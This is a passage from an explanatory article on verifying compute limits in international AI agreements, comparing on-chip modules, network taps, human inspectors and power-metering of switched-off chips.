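A gateway at the edge of the data centre also can't detect a forbidden training run inside. It can only make the finished model difficult to get out, and an operator might be content to use it inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues plan to study additional taps on the cables between the accelerators, which could record the training itself.

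| | On-chip module | Network taps |
|---|---|---|
| What both sides have to trust | The module's designer, factory and key holders | Passive optical parts, the replay facility and the guards |
| What the Verifier can check | Work on each chip | Data that enters or leaves the building |
| Existing chips | May need new firmware or hardware | Need no changes |
| If someone finds a flaw | Update the firmware or replace the chip | Replace the gateway |
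| Presence at the site | Occasional inspections | Constant physical monitoring |

Network taps seem the better starting point for two rival states, because the states could agree on a gateway without first agreeing on who makes the chips. Within one country, constant monitoring of every data centre would be hard to justify if a regulator could trust the chipmaker.

### Inspectors and switched-off chips

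Some proposals would rely on human inspectors at first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, far below the limit of 1.27 × 10²⁶ in the operator's promise. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips while the coalition developed tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms to allow more uses with fewer inspections.

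The draft would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use.

Inspectors don't have to rely on a chipmaker's honesty, but some may work for foreign intelligence services, which is a different risk for the Prover. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Inspectors would also still need measurements or records from the machines, because they can't tell what program a server is running by looking at it.

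Switching the chips off is much easier to verify. *How to Catch a GPU* proposes switching off any hardware that the Verifier can't check. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so even the 4,030 chips that could reach the operator's limit in a year would draw up to 2.8 megawatts. The Verifier could detect that load with its own meter on the building's power supply, without trusting any chip or learning anything about the operator's models.

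Shutdown would leave the operator with $3 billion of idle accelerators, so it makes most sense for a temporary pause or for old chips that can't produce reliable evidence. A state that expelled the inspectors could also reverse the shutdown very quickly. Storing the chips or their power supplies in another country would give the other side more time to respond.
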